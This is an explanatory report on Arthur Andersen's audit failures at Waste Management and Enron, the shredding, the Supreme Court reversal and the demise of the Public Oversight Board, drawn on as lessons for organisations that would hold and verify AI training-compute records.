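# Audit firm failures and the creation of the PCAOB: lessons for custodians of AI compute records

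## Compute records, and how auditors are hired and paid

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the non-profit that regulates the auditors of American public companies. Congress created it through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Until then American auditors had largely policed themselves, although federal law had required public companies to buy audits since the 1930s.

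That history now bears on AI policy because lawmakers in the United States and Europe have started to attach legal duties to AI models according to how much computing power, or compute, went into training them. To apply such rules, a government has to know who owns large numbers of AI chips and how the owners used them, and some organisation has to hold that information. Accounting firms are one candidate, because they already examine confidential records for companies that pay them. How much their history counts for or against them depends on what compute records contain and on what companies hire auditors to do.

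### What compute records contain

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, linked so that they can work on a single job. This job, called a training run, lasts weeks or months. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform.

The simplest compute records list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Usage records show how many hours a chip worked, in which cluster and for whom. Much of this information already exists because cloud companies rent out chips by the hour and log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw to bill their customers (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Those logs do not cover chips that a developer runs on its own premises, and nobody adds up the logs across companies.

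Records of a large training run are more detailed. They include its dates, the cluster, the total FLOP and, in the more demanding proposals, saved snapshots of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An examiner needs the snapshots, and usually the training data and code as well, to confirm that a run happened as described. Records this complete contain the product itself, since anyone who steals the last snapshot has the model.

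Compute records vary widely in sensitivity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat declarations of ownership as the less sensitive kind, since a list of data centres is of limited use to a competitor. They concede that an enemy could use the list to pick military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of use are more sensitive because, in their scheme, these include weights, data and code.

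Some facts between the two look harmless, such as the number of chips used in a run or the number of parameters (weights) in a model, but a rival could use them to work out how large a developer's next model will be and how efficiently the developer trains. Developers may regard a model's architecture and the size of its dataset as proprietary but are less protective of figures on hardware use, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. Many cloud customers encrypt their work so that even the cloud company cannot read it. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that an American rule forcing the company to look inside could breach the Constitution, but that a rule limited to objective figures such as processing power and training time probably would not.

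Governments still want the records because chips are the one ingredient of AI that is hard to copy. Data and algorithms can be sent over a network, but advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers, are expensive and sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that a reliable record of a chip's location would have a more immediate use, showing whether somebody had smuggled it past American export controls.

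Legislators can also write compute thresholds into law. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but legislators used the same figure in state law and later bills. California's statute of September 2025 applies to models above 10^26, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses "systemic risk". Ansari found that the American, European and British regimes all depended on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

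### Checking a run of 10^26 FLOP

The Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, has a theoretical peak of close to 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. No run achieves that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. According to Erben and colleagues, the share they achieve, called utilisation, is typically between 20% and 60%. At 40%, one chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Fifty thousand chips perform 2 × 10^19 and reach 10^26 operations after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. That is 69 million chip-hours, the unit that cloud companies bill.

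An outsider who holds the records can do the same sum to test a developer's declared total:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

The number of chips comes from the ownership register, the hours from billing logs or electricity meters, and the peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the least reliable figure, because it normally comes from the developer's own logs. The same 50,000 chips over the same 58 days yield 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 60%. A developer could therefore report a total below the threshold by understating utilisation, even if it reported its chips and hours accurately.

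A second estimate of total FLOP uses the size of the model and its training data. For most language models, the total is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. If a developer reports the figures for both estimates, the results should agree, though they rarely do exactly. Erben and colleagues put the usual gap at up to a factor of two, and suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. That leaves a wide margin near a legal threshold. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and declared 9 × 10^25 would be within the usual gap. Erben and colleagues also concede that comparing estimates does not expose fraud, since a developer can make up both sets of figures so that they match. Direct proof would require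 access to the hardware.

Legal rules about which compute counts complicate the sum further. The law firm Orrick notes in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that California's threshold covers the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute a developer spends on generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but exclude failed experiments. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. A chip-hour log shows that a chip was busy but not what the work was for, so the checker also needs the developer's description of each job to separate these categories.

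All of this assumes that the register of chips is complete. Suppose a developer declares 40,000 chips running for 58 days, which gives a total of 8 × 10^25, below the threshold. Every invoice and meter reading supports that figure, but another 15,000 chips in an unregistered building were used for the same model. The true total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Nothing in the declared records is false or inconsistent, and even with honest inputs, the parameter-based estimate would differ from the declared total by less than 40%.

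Researchers have tried to narrow the problem with *compute accounting*, Baker and colleagues' term for showing that a developer's declared jobs add up to nearly all the compute it has. A developer with 100,000 H100s has 139 million chip-hours available in 58 days. The run in the example accounts for half of them, and the developer must show that the rest went to customer service, small experiments or something else that an examiner can verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators keep a registry of jobs for this purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use the method to prove that it ran no forbidden job, by showing that permitted jobs filled its whole capacity.

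The result also depends on the utilisation that the checker assumes. If the checker assumes 50% when the true figure is 40%, the declared run explains only 56 million chip-hours instead of 69 million, and an innocent developer is left with 14 million that it cannot account for. If the checker assumes 40% and the developer secretly achieves 50%, the developer could use the same 14 million chip-hours for an undeclared run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues would lean towards the high assumption and help honest developers to meet it. Compute accounting works only inside clusters that the checker knows about. Finding the others takes separate evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images or a whistleblower.

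### Shavit's design for monitoring training runs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is the most influential attempt to close these gaps with hardware, and one of the earliest. The paper, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model, proposes a system with parts at three points.

Software built into the chip would pause at random moments, copy the piece of the model then in memory and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that can't be used to rebuild the weights, but lets anyone who later receives them confirm that they match. The developer would keep a training transcript in the data centre, with the settings, the data in order and the weights at regular intervals. To test a transcript, an inspector would rerun a few short segments on a small isolated cluster that both sides trust, and check whether each ended close to the next saved set of weights.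 Governments would maintain a directory linking every chip's serial number to its owner from the factory onwards. Inspectors would draw chips from it at random, confirm that their owners still had them, read the fingerprints and look for tampering.

Random sampling keeps the workload manageable. A developer that spread a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP over a year would need about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If it owned 100,000, a chip drawn at random would have a 4% chance of belonging to the run. If each chip in the run saved a snapshot every ten days on average, it would have a 95% chance (1 − e^−3) of having saved at least one in the past month. Each draw therefore has a 3.8% chance of catching the run, and 60 draws over the year give a 90% chance of catching it at least once. For the whole world, with 10 million fast chips and a smaller target of 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections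 a year and about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips.

The design has gaps, most of which Shavit listed. Nobody had a reliable way to rule out a forged transcript, and other researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the test. Chips used for AI training are also used for climate modelling, so some would need an exemption. Hundreds of thousands of these chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Governments could not locate all of them, and inspectors can only select chips that are listed in the directory.

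Three years later, Ansari still classified on-chip metering as a research project, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Unless chipmakers beat that schedule, compute records will depend for some years on invoices, logs, meter readings and physical counts. Accountants are appealing as auditors of these records in large part because they know that kind of evidence well.

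### The four tasks of a custodian

A custodian, the organisation in charge of such records, would have four jobs. It would *receive* records from developers, cloud companies and chip sellers, and notice when an expected record was missing. It would *check* them against each other and against physical evidence. It would *keep* them safe from thieves, from its own staff and from an owner who wanted to alter them afterwards. And it would *release* them, or a conclusion drawn from them, to a regulator, another government or the public, but only once certain conditions were met.

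Compute records may have to be kept for a long time. Under a rule like California's, a model that is below the threshold this year may cross it next year through fine-tuning, so the figures for the first run must be kept until then. The custodian need not store the weights, though. In Shavit's scheme, the developer keeps the transcript and hands over only hashes, which are useless to a thief but prevent the developer from substituting a different file later. Disclosure can be limited too. Baker and colleagues describe sealed computers, inspected by both sides, that take in a developer's secrets and output little more than a verdict on compliance.

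A custodian could do well at one task and badly at another. It might check records carefully but have poor computer security, which would endanger everyone whose records it held, or it might store records securely but never let a regulator see them. Proposals differ on whether one body should do all four tasks.

### How an ordinary company audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts. An outside accounting firm examines them and signs an opinion, which the company publishes with the accounts. In the United States, the audit committee of a public company's board, made up of directors who are not managers, appoints and can dismiss the firm, and agrees on its fee. Shareholders often vote to ratify the choice. The company pays the fee, which at the largest companies runs to tens of millions of dollars a year.

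Under the client-pays model, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Investors and lenders most need the auditor to be tough, but they don't directly choose or pay it. The model is practical because it costs taxpayers nothing and the contract gives the audit firm access to the company's premises, staff and books. But both sides know that an auditor who refuses to sign may lose the client.

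Auditors test a sample of transactions, write to banks to confirm balances, attend stock counts in warehouses and concentrate on errors large enough to matter to an investor, which the profession calls material. A clean opinion, formally "unqualified", states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position under the accounting rules. Because the testing is limited, the opinion offers reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence, and does not guarantee that the company is honest or sound. An auditor with reservations can issue a qualified opinion, declare the accounts misleading in an adverse opinion, or disclaim any opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, generally rejects filings without a clean opinion, so most disagreements end in private, with the company changing its figures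 or the auditor accepting them.

The auditor's opinion is supported by a file of working papers, which contains the plan, the tests, copies of key documents and the reasoning behind each judgement. Under current American standards, an experienced auditor who did not work on the audit must be able to follow the file, and the firm must keep it for seven years. The file belongs to the audit firm, not the client. Outsiders rarely see it, because the firm owes its client confidentiality and opens the file mainly to regulators and courts with the legal power to demand it.

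Independence means having no ties that would lead the auditor to favour the client. An auditor may not own the client's shares, make its management decisions or audit its own firm's work. The standard also covers appearance. Under the SEC's test, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the circumstances would doubt that the firm could judge impartially. The audit fee does not disqualify an auditor, though it is the largest financial link between most auditors and their clients.

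Auditing closely matches one of the four tasks, *checking*. Auditors counting stock already do something similar to reconciling chip-hours with invoices, or serial numbers with the machines in a hall. In both kinds of work, it is far easier to confirm that a recorded asset exists than that nothing is missing from the records. Enron kept debts in partnerships outside its accounts, and a developer could similarly keep chips in a building outside the register. Auditing also has a rough equivalent of *receiving*, since auditors request documents and chase missing ones, though they do this with one client at a time rather than a whole industry.

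Auditors mainly check a company's books and give opinions on them. They do little of the other two tasks, keeping records and releasing them. They keep their own notes and extracts, but the books stay with the company, and few of the extracts would be worth as much to a spy as a frontier model's weights. They publish a signed opinion and otherwise stay silent unless the law compels them to speak. A custodian would have to keep other people's secrets for years and apply the conditions for handing them over, perhaps to a foreign government and against the wishes of the company that supplied them. The history of auditing therefore offers direct evidence about checking for a fee, but much thinner evidence about keeping and releasing records.

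## How Arthur Andersen failed at Enron

Arthur Andersen was an 89-year-old Chicago partnership, one of the Big Five accounting firms. By its own count it had 28,000 partners and staff in the United States and 2,300 audit clients, or 17% of all American public companies. Its client Enron had grown from a regional gas supplier in Houston into a trader of gas, electricity and other commodities. For most of 2001, Enron ranked seventh among American companies by reported revenue. It went bankrupt that December, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies the following August.

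Three things went wrong at Andersen. Its auditors knew of serious problems in Enron's accounts and did not report them, which was a failure of both checking and release. Its staff destroyed documents, which was a failure of keeping. Then the firm collapsed, and all its clients had to find new auditors. If a custodian of compute records collapsed in the same way, all its work would stop at once.

Much of the evidence comes from people with something to lose. The fullest account of Enron's partnerships is William Powers's *Report of the Special Investigation* (2002), which Enron's board commissioned. Andersen would not let its staff talk to Powers, and one of its managing partners dismissed the report as a "self-review" that shifted the blame, as CNN reported in *Enron scathed in report* (2002). The prosecutors gave their version in an indictment, *United States of America against Arthur Andersen,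 LLP* (2002), filed in federal court in the Southern District of Texas. *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a reader for law students, reprints long extracts from Powers's report together with Andersen's internal rules on documents and its replies to the prosecutors. Andersen and the prosecutors agreed on most of the dates but disagreed about what Andersen's people intended and how far up the firm the responsibility went.

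### Waste Management, the earlier warning

Four months before the shredding began, Andersen settled a case with the SEC over another client, the refuse company Waste Management. The company had admitted to overstating its pre-tax profits by $1.43 billion, then the largest restatement in the SEC's history. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), Andersen's auditors had recognised as early as 1988 that Waste Management was using "aggressive" methods to raise its earnings, some of which broke the accounting rules.

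In the 1993 audit of Waste Management, Andersen's team counted $128 million of errors. Correcting them would have cut net income before special items by 12%, and the company refused. Andersen's manual required the team to consult senior partners once uncorrected errors passed 8% of income. The team did so, and the question reached the firm's managing partner. The senior partners approved a clean opinion. They justified it by comparing only that year's new errors with the year's income, although the manual's preferred method also counted errors from earlier years.

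In return, Waste Management's executives signed a private list of "action steps", agreeing to write off most of the old errors over five to seven years. They fell behind almost immediately. In 1995 they offset $160 million of expenses and past errors against an unrelated gain of the same size, without disclosing this in the accounts, and Andersen again gave a clean opinion. Andersen's partners told the audit committee how large the uncorrected errors were and later complained to it that management was not following the plan. Investors saw only four consecutive clean opinions. The company corrected its accounts after new managers arrived in late 1997 and reviewed the books.

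The SEC also described how fees from Waste Management affected Robert Allgyer, the Andersen partner in charge of the audit. Waste Management had frozen its audit fee but let Andersen earn more from "special work". Between 1991 and 1997, Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits, and Andersen and its consulting affiliate billed nearly $18 million for other work. Allgyer was also marketing director of Andersen's Chicago office, and his pay depended partly on the firm's billings to Waste Management. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer Waste Management had employed as a public company was a former Andersen auditor.

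Andersen paid $7 million to settle, neither admitting nor denying the findings. It was the largest civil penalty any Big Five firm had faced, according to CNN's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001), but it came to little more than a quarter of what Andersen and its affiliate had billed the client. A federal court also ordered the firm not to break the securities fraud law again. That order allowed the SEC to suspend Andersen from practising before it, which would have stopped the firm from auditing public companies, but the SEC issued a formal reprimand instead.

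### What Enron paid

In 2000, Enron reportedly paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, or about a million dollars a week in total. These fees were just over half of one percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was about $9.3 billion in its 2001 financial year, so on these figures the firm could have afforded to lose Enron as a client.

Losing Enron would have hurt the Houston office more than the firm as a whole. Enron was the largest client in Andersen's Gulf Coast region, according to the indictment, and Andersen's team had its own work space inside Enron's building. The firm did internal audit work for Enron as well as the external audit, so its auditors were examining systems that their colleagues had helped to run. If Andersen paid its Houston partners as it had paid Allgyer, they had far more at stake in keeping Enron than the client's share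 of the firm's revenue would suggest.

### How the Raptors hid losses

Enron owned stakes in other companies, valued many of them at market prices and counted each rise as profit. If prices fell, it would have to report losses. In 2000 it set up the Raptors, four companies that existed only on paper to hold assets and sign contracts, to keep those losses out of its results. The outside investor in the first Raptor was LJM2, a partnership that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed and profited from.

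Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave a vehicle like this out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled the vehicle and had put in at least 3% of its capital, with that money at real risk. The figures below are invented, but the steps are a simplified version of those used in the first Raptor.

1. Enron holds shares in a technology company worth $100 million. It sets up a vehicle and puts in $97 million of Enron's own shares. The outside partnership adds $3 million in cash, exactly 3%.
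2. Enron pays the vehicle $4 million for an option on Enron's share price, and the vehicle passes the money to the partnership. The partnership now has its $3 million back, with $1 million of profit.
3. The vehicle promises to pay Enron for any fall in the value of the technology shares.
4. The technology shares fall to $40 million. Enron records a loss of $60 million and a payment of $60 million due from the vehicle. Its reported profit does not change.
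5. Enron's own share price halves. The vehicle now holds $51.5 million and owes $60 million, so Enron cannot collect $8.5 million of what it has recorded.

Enron's shareholders bear the $60 million loss just as they would have without the insurance-like promise in step 3, because the vehicle has almost nothing to pay with except Enron's own shares. In the real transaction, LJM2 put in $30 million and received $41 million before the vehicle began to insure anything, according to Powers. Enron bought an option on about seven million of its own shares, and Powers and his colleagues could find no business purpose for the purchase. Notes apparently taken by Enron's corporate secretary suggest that managers told a board committee that the structure did not transfer economic risk.

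An auditor should have objected at two points. After step 2 the outside investor had nothing left to lose, so in substance the vehicle belonged to Enron. Andersen should have insisted that Enron include it in the accounts. Enron's debt to itself would then have cancelled out, and the $60 million loss would have appeared. Even if Andersen accepted the vehicle as independent, it should have insisted at step 5 that Enron report the money it could not collect.

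Andersen let both pass. Enron's annual report for 2000 showed about $500 million of revenue from the Raptors, almost all of it profit. Andersen and Enron also made a simpler mistake in the same transactions, recording hundreds of millions of dollars as an increase in shareholders' equity, the owners' stake in the company, when it should have been a decrease. Correcting that mistake reduced Enron's equity by about $1.2 billion in October 2001.

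### What Andersen's people knew, and whom they told

Step 5 happened early in 2001. In February, two of the Raptors owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay, and by March the shortfall was about $500 million. On 26 March Enron restructured the Raptors, using about $800 million of contracts on its own shares, to avoid a charge against that quarter's earnings. The restructuring depended on treating them as a single pool, so that the stronger ones covered the weaker ones' shortfalls.

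Andersen had a central group of accounting specialists, the Professional Standards Group, to advise audit teams on hard questions. The Houston team approved the pooling against the group's advice. The Supreme Court later noted that Andersen's own experts considered the pooling a plain breach of accounting principles. Carl Bass, a Houston partner in the group, had repeatedly objected to Enron's accounting. Andersen took him off Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained about him, and prosecutors later named him as a potential witness, according to the Herald-Standard's *Arthur Andersen on trial for shredding Enron documents*.

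The specialists could advise the Houston team but not stop it from signing. At Waste Management, by contrast, the senior partners could have refused to issue an opinion but chose not to. A custodian of compute records might have its own technical group to judge, for example, whether a developer's utilisation figure was believable. That group would need the power to block a finding, and some protection from developers who wanted its members replaced.

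Partners outside Houston were also worried. On 5 February 2001 a group of partners met to discuss Enron's dealings with Fastow's partnerships, and reportedly decided to suggest that Enron set up a special committee of directors to review whether the deals were fair. Two of them, Thomas Bauer and David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, attended Enron's audit committee meeting a week later. Duncan reported that Andersen had found no material weaknesses and would give a clean opinion on the company's internal controls. Investigators heard that the committee also met the two men without Enron's managers present, to ask whether they had any concerns. The Powers Report found no evidence that either man brought up the partnerships.

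Andersen had given some warning. Its slides for that meeting listed the related-party deals among five areas for attention, with the comment that they added "scrutiny risk". Senators later included an earlier Andersen presentation, from February 1999, in the exhibits for a hearing on the board's role, along with a chart of red flags the directors had known about (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Senate Hearing 107-511* (2002)). But general warnings about risk are much easier to overlook than a statement that the auditors want a committee to investigate the chief financial officer.

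The directors relied on Andersen. In presenting the first Raptor to them, managers listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk and Andersen's review as one of the reasons not to worry. But Andersen was checking its own work, because it had helped to structure many of the partnership deals and to work out their accounting. CNN put Andersen's fees for work on the partnerships at $5.7 million.

Some of Andersen's failure was in its examination of Enron's controls. Enron had promised its board controls on the partnership deals, including an approval form for each one. Powers's team found forms with missing signatures, forms completed after the deal had closed, and a template with the boxes confirming compliance already ticked. In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported, directly or indirectly, to Fastow, who was on the other side. Andersen had agreed to examine the company's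 controls but reported none of these problems, and Powers could not establish why.

Andersen argued that Enron had deceived it. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco, an older partnership, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. That may well be true, since Powers found no evidence that any Enron director except the company's president knew an Enron employee was running Chewco. But deception does not explain Andersen's failure over the Raptors, where its Houston team had the specialists' advice and ignored it.

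In October 2001, Enron was about to describe a set of losses as "non-recurring", which Andersen believed had no basis. According to the indictment, Andersen advised Enron not to use the term and put its objections on file in case of a lawsuit, but did nothing to correct the statement after Enron published it.

A custodian of compute records could repeat this failure even if its examiners were good. Suppose its staff concluded that a developer's total compute was probably above the legal threshold. They could write a memo, ask the developer to improve next year's figures and renew the contract. To prevent that, a law could require the custodian to send certain findings to the regulator by a fixed date, whether or not the developer agreed with them.

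### The shredding

Andersen issued its written rules on documents, Policy Statement No. 760, in February 2000. The policy, reprinted by Baird and Picker, required staff to keep one central file for each audit, containing only what was essential to support the firm's conclusions. They had to destroy drafts, notes and superseded papers by the end of the audit at the latest, and the working papers after six years, a period based on US time limits for lawsuits. They had to stop destroying documents if anyone advised the firm of litigation or subpoenas about the work. The policy carried the name of Robert Kutsenda, the head of global risk management. In the Waste Management case, the SEC found that Kutsenda knew or should have known that the company's 1995 accounts did not deserve a clean opinion.

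On 9 October 2001 Andersen, expecting lawsuits over Enron, hired a New York law firm. The next day a Houston partner urged 89 employees, ten of them from the Enron team, to follow Andersen's document policy. He told them that if they destroyed documents under the normal policy and someone sued the next day, "that's great", according to the court's opinion as quoted in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Project Corporate Counsel Part II*. On 12 October Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer in Chicago, emailed Houston a reminder of the policy. She later told Congress that she had not instructed anyone to destroy Enron documents.

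Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million on 16 October and told analysts about the $1.2 billion cut in equity. The SEC wrote to Enron the next day asking for information, and by 19 October Enron had told Andersen about the inquiry. In a conference call on 20 October, Andersen's managers decided that the Houston team should assemble documents to help Enron answer the SEC.

Three days later the partners on the Enron team called urgent, compulsory meetings and, according to the indictment, told staff to destroy Enron documents immediately, working overtime if necessary. The shredder at Andersen's office in the Enron building ran almost constantly. Staff also sent dozens of trunks of paper to the firm's main Houston office. An office manager there later testified to an "abnormal volume" of Enron material, Fox News reported in *In Depositions, Arthur Andersen Staffers Detail Shred Room*.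 Several employees testified that large-scale shredding was routine and that they had suspected nothing. Staff deleted emails and files too, and the Houston team passed similar instructions to colleagues in Portland and London. The team heard that there could be "no more shredding" only after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena on 8 November.

Andersen itself reported the destruction to the authorities, but disputed its importance. Its lawyers pointed out that 1,500 boxes of papers and the central working-paper files had survived, and that technicians had recovered thousands of deleted emails from backup tapes. An administrator had checked the trunks to make sure no working papers went into the shredder. The lawyers also argued that the staff had thrown away only what they would normally discard at the end of an audit, and that the policy did not clearly cover an inquiry into a client.

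The lawyers' last point is hard to accept, because the policy gave an SEC investigation as an example of when to delay destroying working papers and didn't require that Andersen be the target. They were right that the formal file survived, but the other documents were also valuable. A central file holds the reasons for the opinion the firm gave, while disagreements and doubts tend to be in emails and drafts. An internal email revealed the partners' concerns of February 2001.

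A custodian's designers would have to plan for the same motive to destroy files, because the custodian's files would show what it had known and when. The custodian could lodge hashes of its files with an outside body, as developers would in Shavit's scheme. Hashes would reveal that a file was missing but could not restore it, so a second organisation would also need to hold a copy. The emails that Andersen's staff deleted could be recovered only from surviving backup tapes.

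### The indictment and the loss of the clients

The Justice Department gave Andersen until 9 a.m. on 14 March 2002 to plead guilty to obstruction of justice. The firm's lawyers replied on 13 March, in a letter that Baird and Picker reprinted. They offered to accept a court-style monitor, a penalty aimed at the Houston office and the dismissal of those responsible if the government postponed prosecution. They warned that charging the whole firm could destroy it, although more than 99% of its people had nothing to do with Enron. The government refused and unsealed the indictment on 14 March.

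Delta Air Lines, Merck and other large clients had already left. The rest now had to consider what would happen if a jury convicted the firm, since SEC rules bar convicted felons from practising before the commission. To limit the damage, the SEC let companies that could not or would not use Andersen file unaudited accounts, and generally gave them 60 days to replace these with audited ones, according to CNN (2002).

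On 9 April Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction and agreed to cooperate with the prosecutors. In May Deloitte announced that it would hire about 2,000 of Andersen's staff, including nearly 200 partners, according to the Los Angeles Times's *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*. A jury convicted Andersen in June, and in August the firm lost its Texas licence and left public accounting. Little of the firm remained by October, when it was sentenced to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The general counsel of the US Chamber of Commerce told Totenberg (2005), in *Supreme Court Throws Out Arthur Andersen Conviction*, that well over 20,000 people had lost their jobs, though many of them found work with competitors such as Deloitte.

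Andersen's clients suffered considerable disruption, but each still had its own books, which a new auditor could examine afresh. If a custodian of compute records failed while holding the only complete register of chips, or the only hashes of a finished training run, a successor could not recreate them. Governments would need copies elsewhere, and a legal power to transfer the records before creditors, departing staff or a buyer got hold of them.

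A $7 million fine was too small to matter to a firm with billions in revenue, while a criminal charge put Andersen out of business and left the largest American companies with four big audit firms to choose from. Andersen's lawyers had cited this concentration in arguing against prosecution. If two or three accounting firms held the compute records of a whole industry, they could make the same argument. A regulator would therefore need penalties between a small fine and closure, such as replacing a firm's managers or moving some of its records to another custodian.

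### The Supreme Court's reversal

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. Prosecutors had used a law that made it a crime to "corruptly persuade" another person to withhold or destroy documents with the intention of keeping them from an official proceeding, and the case depended on what those two words meant. *Significant Meaninglessness*, a commentary published by the Cato Institute, records that the trial judge told the jury "corruptly" meant having an improper purpose, such as an intent to "subvert, undermine, or impede" the fact-finding of an official proceeding.

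The justices found the jury instructions too loose. Chief Justice Rehnquist called it striking "how little culpability the instructions required". A manager who tells staff to follow an ordinary retention policy may well intend to keep papers away from the government, and that is not always a crime. To convict, the jury had to find that Andersen's people knew they were doing wrong. It also had to find that they had a particular official proceeding in mind, as Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* explains.

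The Court ruled only on the judge's instructions to the jury and did not find Andersen innocent. Legal experts told The New York Times that the ruling left open whether the firm had acted with criminal intent, and a properly instructed jury might still have convicted. The Justice Department, in the *Statement of Acting Assistant Attorney General John C. Richter* (2005), defended its decision to bring the charge. But with the firm gone, a second trial had little point. In December 2005 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2005), returned the case to the trial court at the government's request, and the prosecutors dropped it. By then Congress had long since passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

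### How much one case can prove

The Enron case alone shows that Andersen's safeguards were not enough. The firm had specialists to review difficult accounting, a manual that sent large errors up to senior partners, a written document policy that covered litigation, and a regulator that had just penalised it. The Houston team got past all of them. Anyone who proposes the same safeguards for compute records has to explain what would make them stronger.

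It is much harder to show from Enron that the client's fees caused the failure. The fees gave Andersen's Houston partners a motive, but Enron's managers also concealed facts, the transactions were extremely complicated, and Duncan may have trusted his own judgement over the specialists'. About 2,300 companies chose and paid Andersen in the same way, and most never had a scandal. The evidence on pay is better at Waste Management, but Andersen was the auditor there too, and both cases became public because the accounts proved unreliable. When an auditor persuades a client to correct its figures before publication, outsiders usually never find out. Researchers therefore need large samples that include successful audits.

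The case is also little help in judging whether an accounting firm would protect a developer's secrets from thieves or rivals, because nobody accused Andersen of leaking Enron's secrets.

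## What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed and what it left alone

Before 2002 the accounting profession did most of the routine supervision of Andersen and its competitors. About 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 public companies, belonged to a section of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national association. Members had to change the partner in charge of each public-company audit from time to time and have a second partner review the work before the firm signed the audit report. Every three years they also had to have other accountants test their quality controls in a peer review. For the largest firms, the reviewer was usually a rival. A five-member Public Oversight Board, which the profession had set up in 1977 and funded from the firms' dues, oversaw the reviews, according to its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

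### Andersen's last peer review

Andersen passed a review by Deloitte, which looked at 240 of Andersen's audits for the year to August 2001 and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte's previous review, in 1998, had also reported no problems, although Waste Management restated its accounts that year.

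Deloitte had nearly finished the later review in November 2001 when Enron announced that it would restate four years of accounts. Deloitte then extended the review, examining a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office and checking how Houston and three other offices handled special-purpose vehicles, related-party deals and errors that clients had declined to correct. It did not examine the Enron audits, because peer reviewers normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. Staff of the Public Oversight Board spent about 700 hours monitoring the review and agreed with its clean result. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte still criticised some of Andersen's documentation, its communication with audit committees and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for what they have told the auditor.

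In fairness to Deloitte, a peer review gave an opinion on a firm's system and did not vouch for any single audit. But a reviewer who skips audits in litigation skips those most likely to show the system failing. According to an unpublished SEC draft that the Wall Street Journal described and the magazine CFO summarised, Big Five reviewers often found major flaws in each other's audits and still gave high marks in the published reports. An SEC spokeswoman said the draft "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt, a lawyer who had represented all five firms, became chairman, CNN reported, though nobody produced evidence that Pitt had cancelled it.

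### Why the Public Oversight Board gave up

The Public Oversight Board relied on the audit firms for money and documents, and could not count on getting either. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant asked it to check whether large firms were obeying the independence rules. Weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of those rules. In May 2000 the profession's section for public-company auditors refused to pay for the checks. The Big Five later agreed to a narrower review, but by January 2002 the board still had not received papers it had requested from them six months earlier.

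The Public Oversight Board had few ways to enforce its demands. A new charter in 2001 capped its budget at $5.2 million, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The profession's investigators had no power to subpoena records or witnesses. They also could not keep the information they gathered from being used in court, which delayed investigations into alleged audit failures. In 2000, a panel recommended that peer reviewers treat the board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client, but the committee that ran the reviews refused.

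On 17 January 2002 Pitt proposed a new regulator, after discussing it with the profession but not with the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board's members voted to disband, partly because they feared the public would otherwise believe they were still overseeing auditors. AI developers could easily set up a similar association, which they would finance and use to review one another's compute declarations. It would probably seem credible until it asked its members for something they did not want to hand over.

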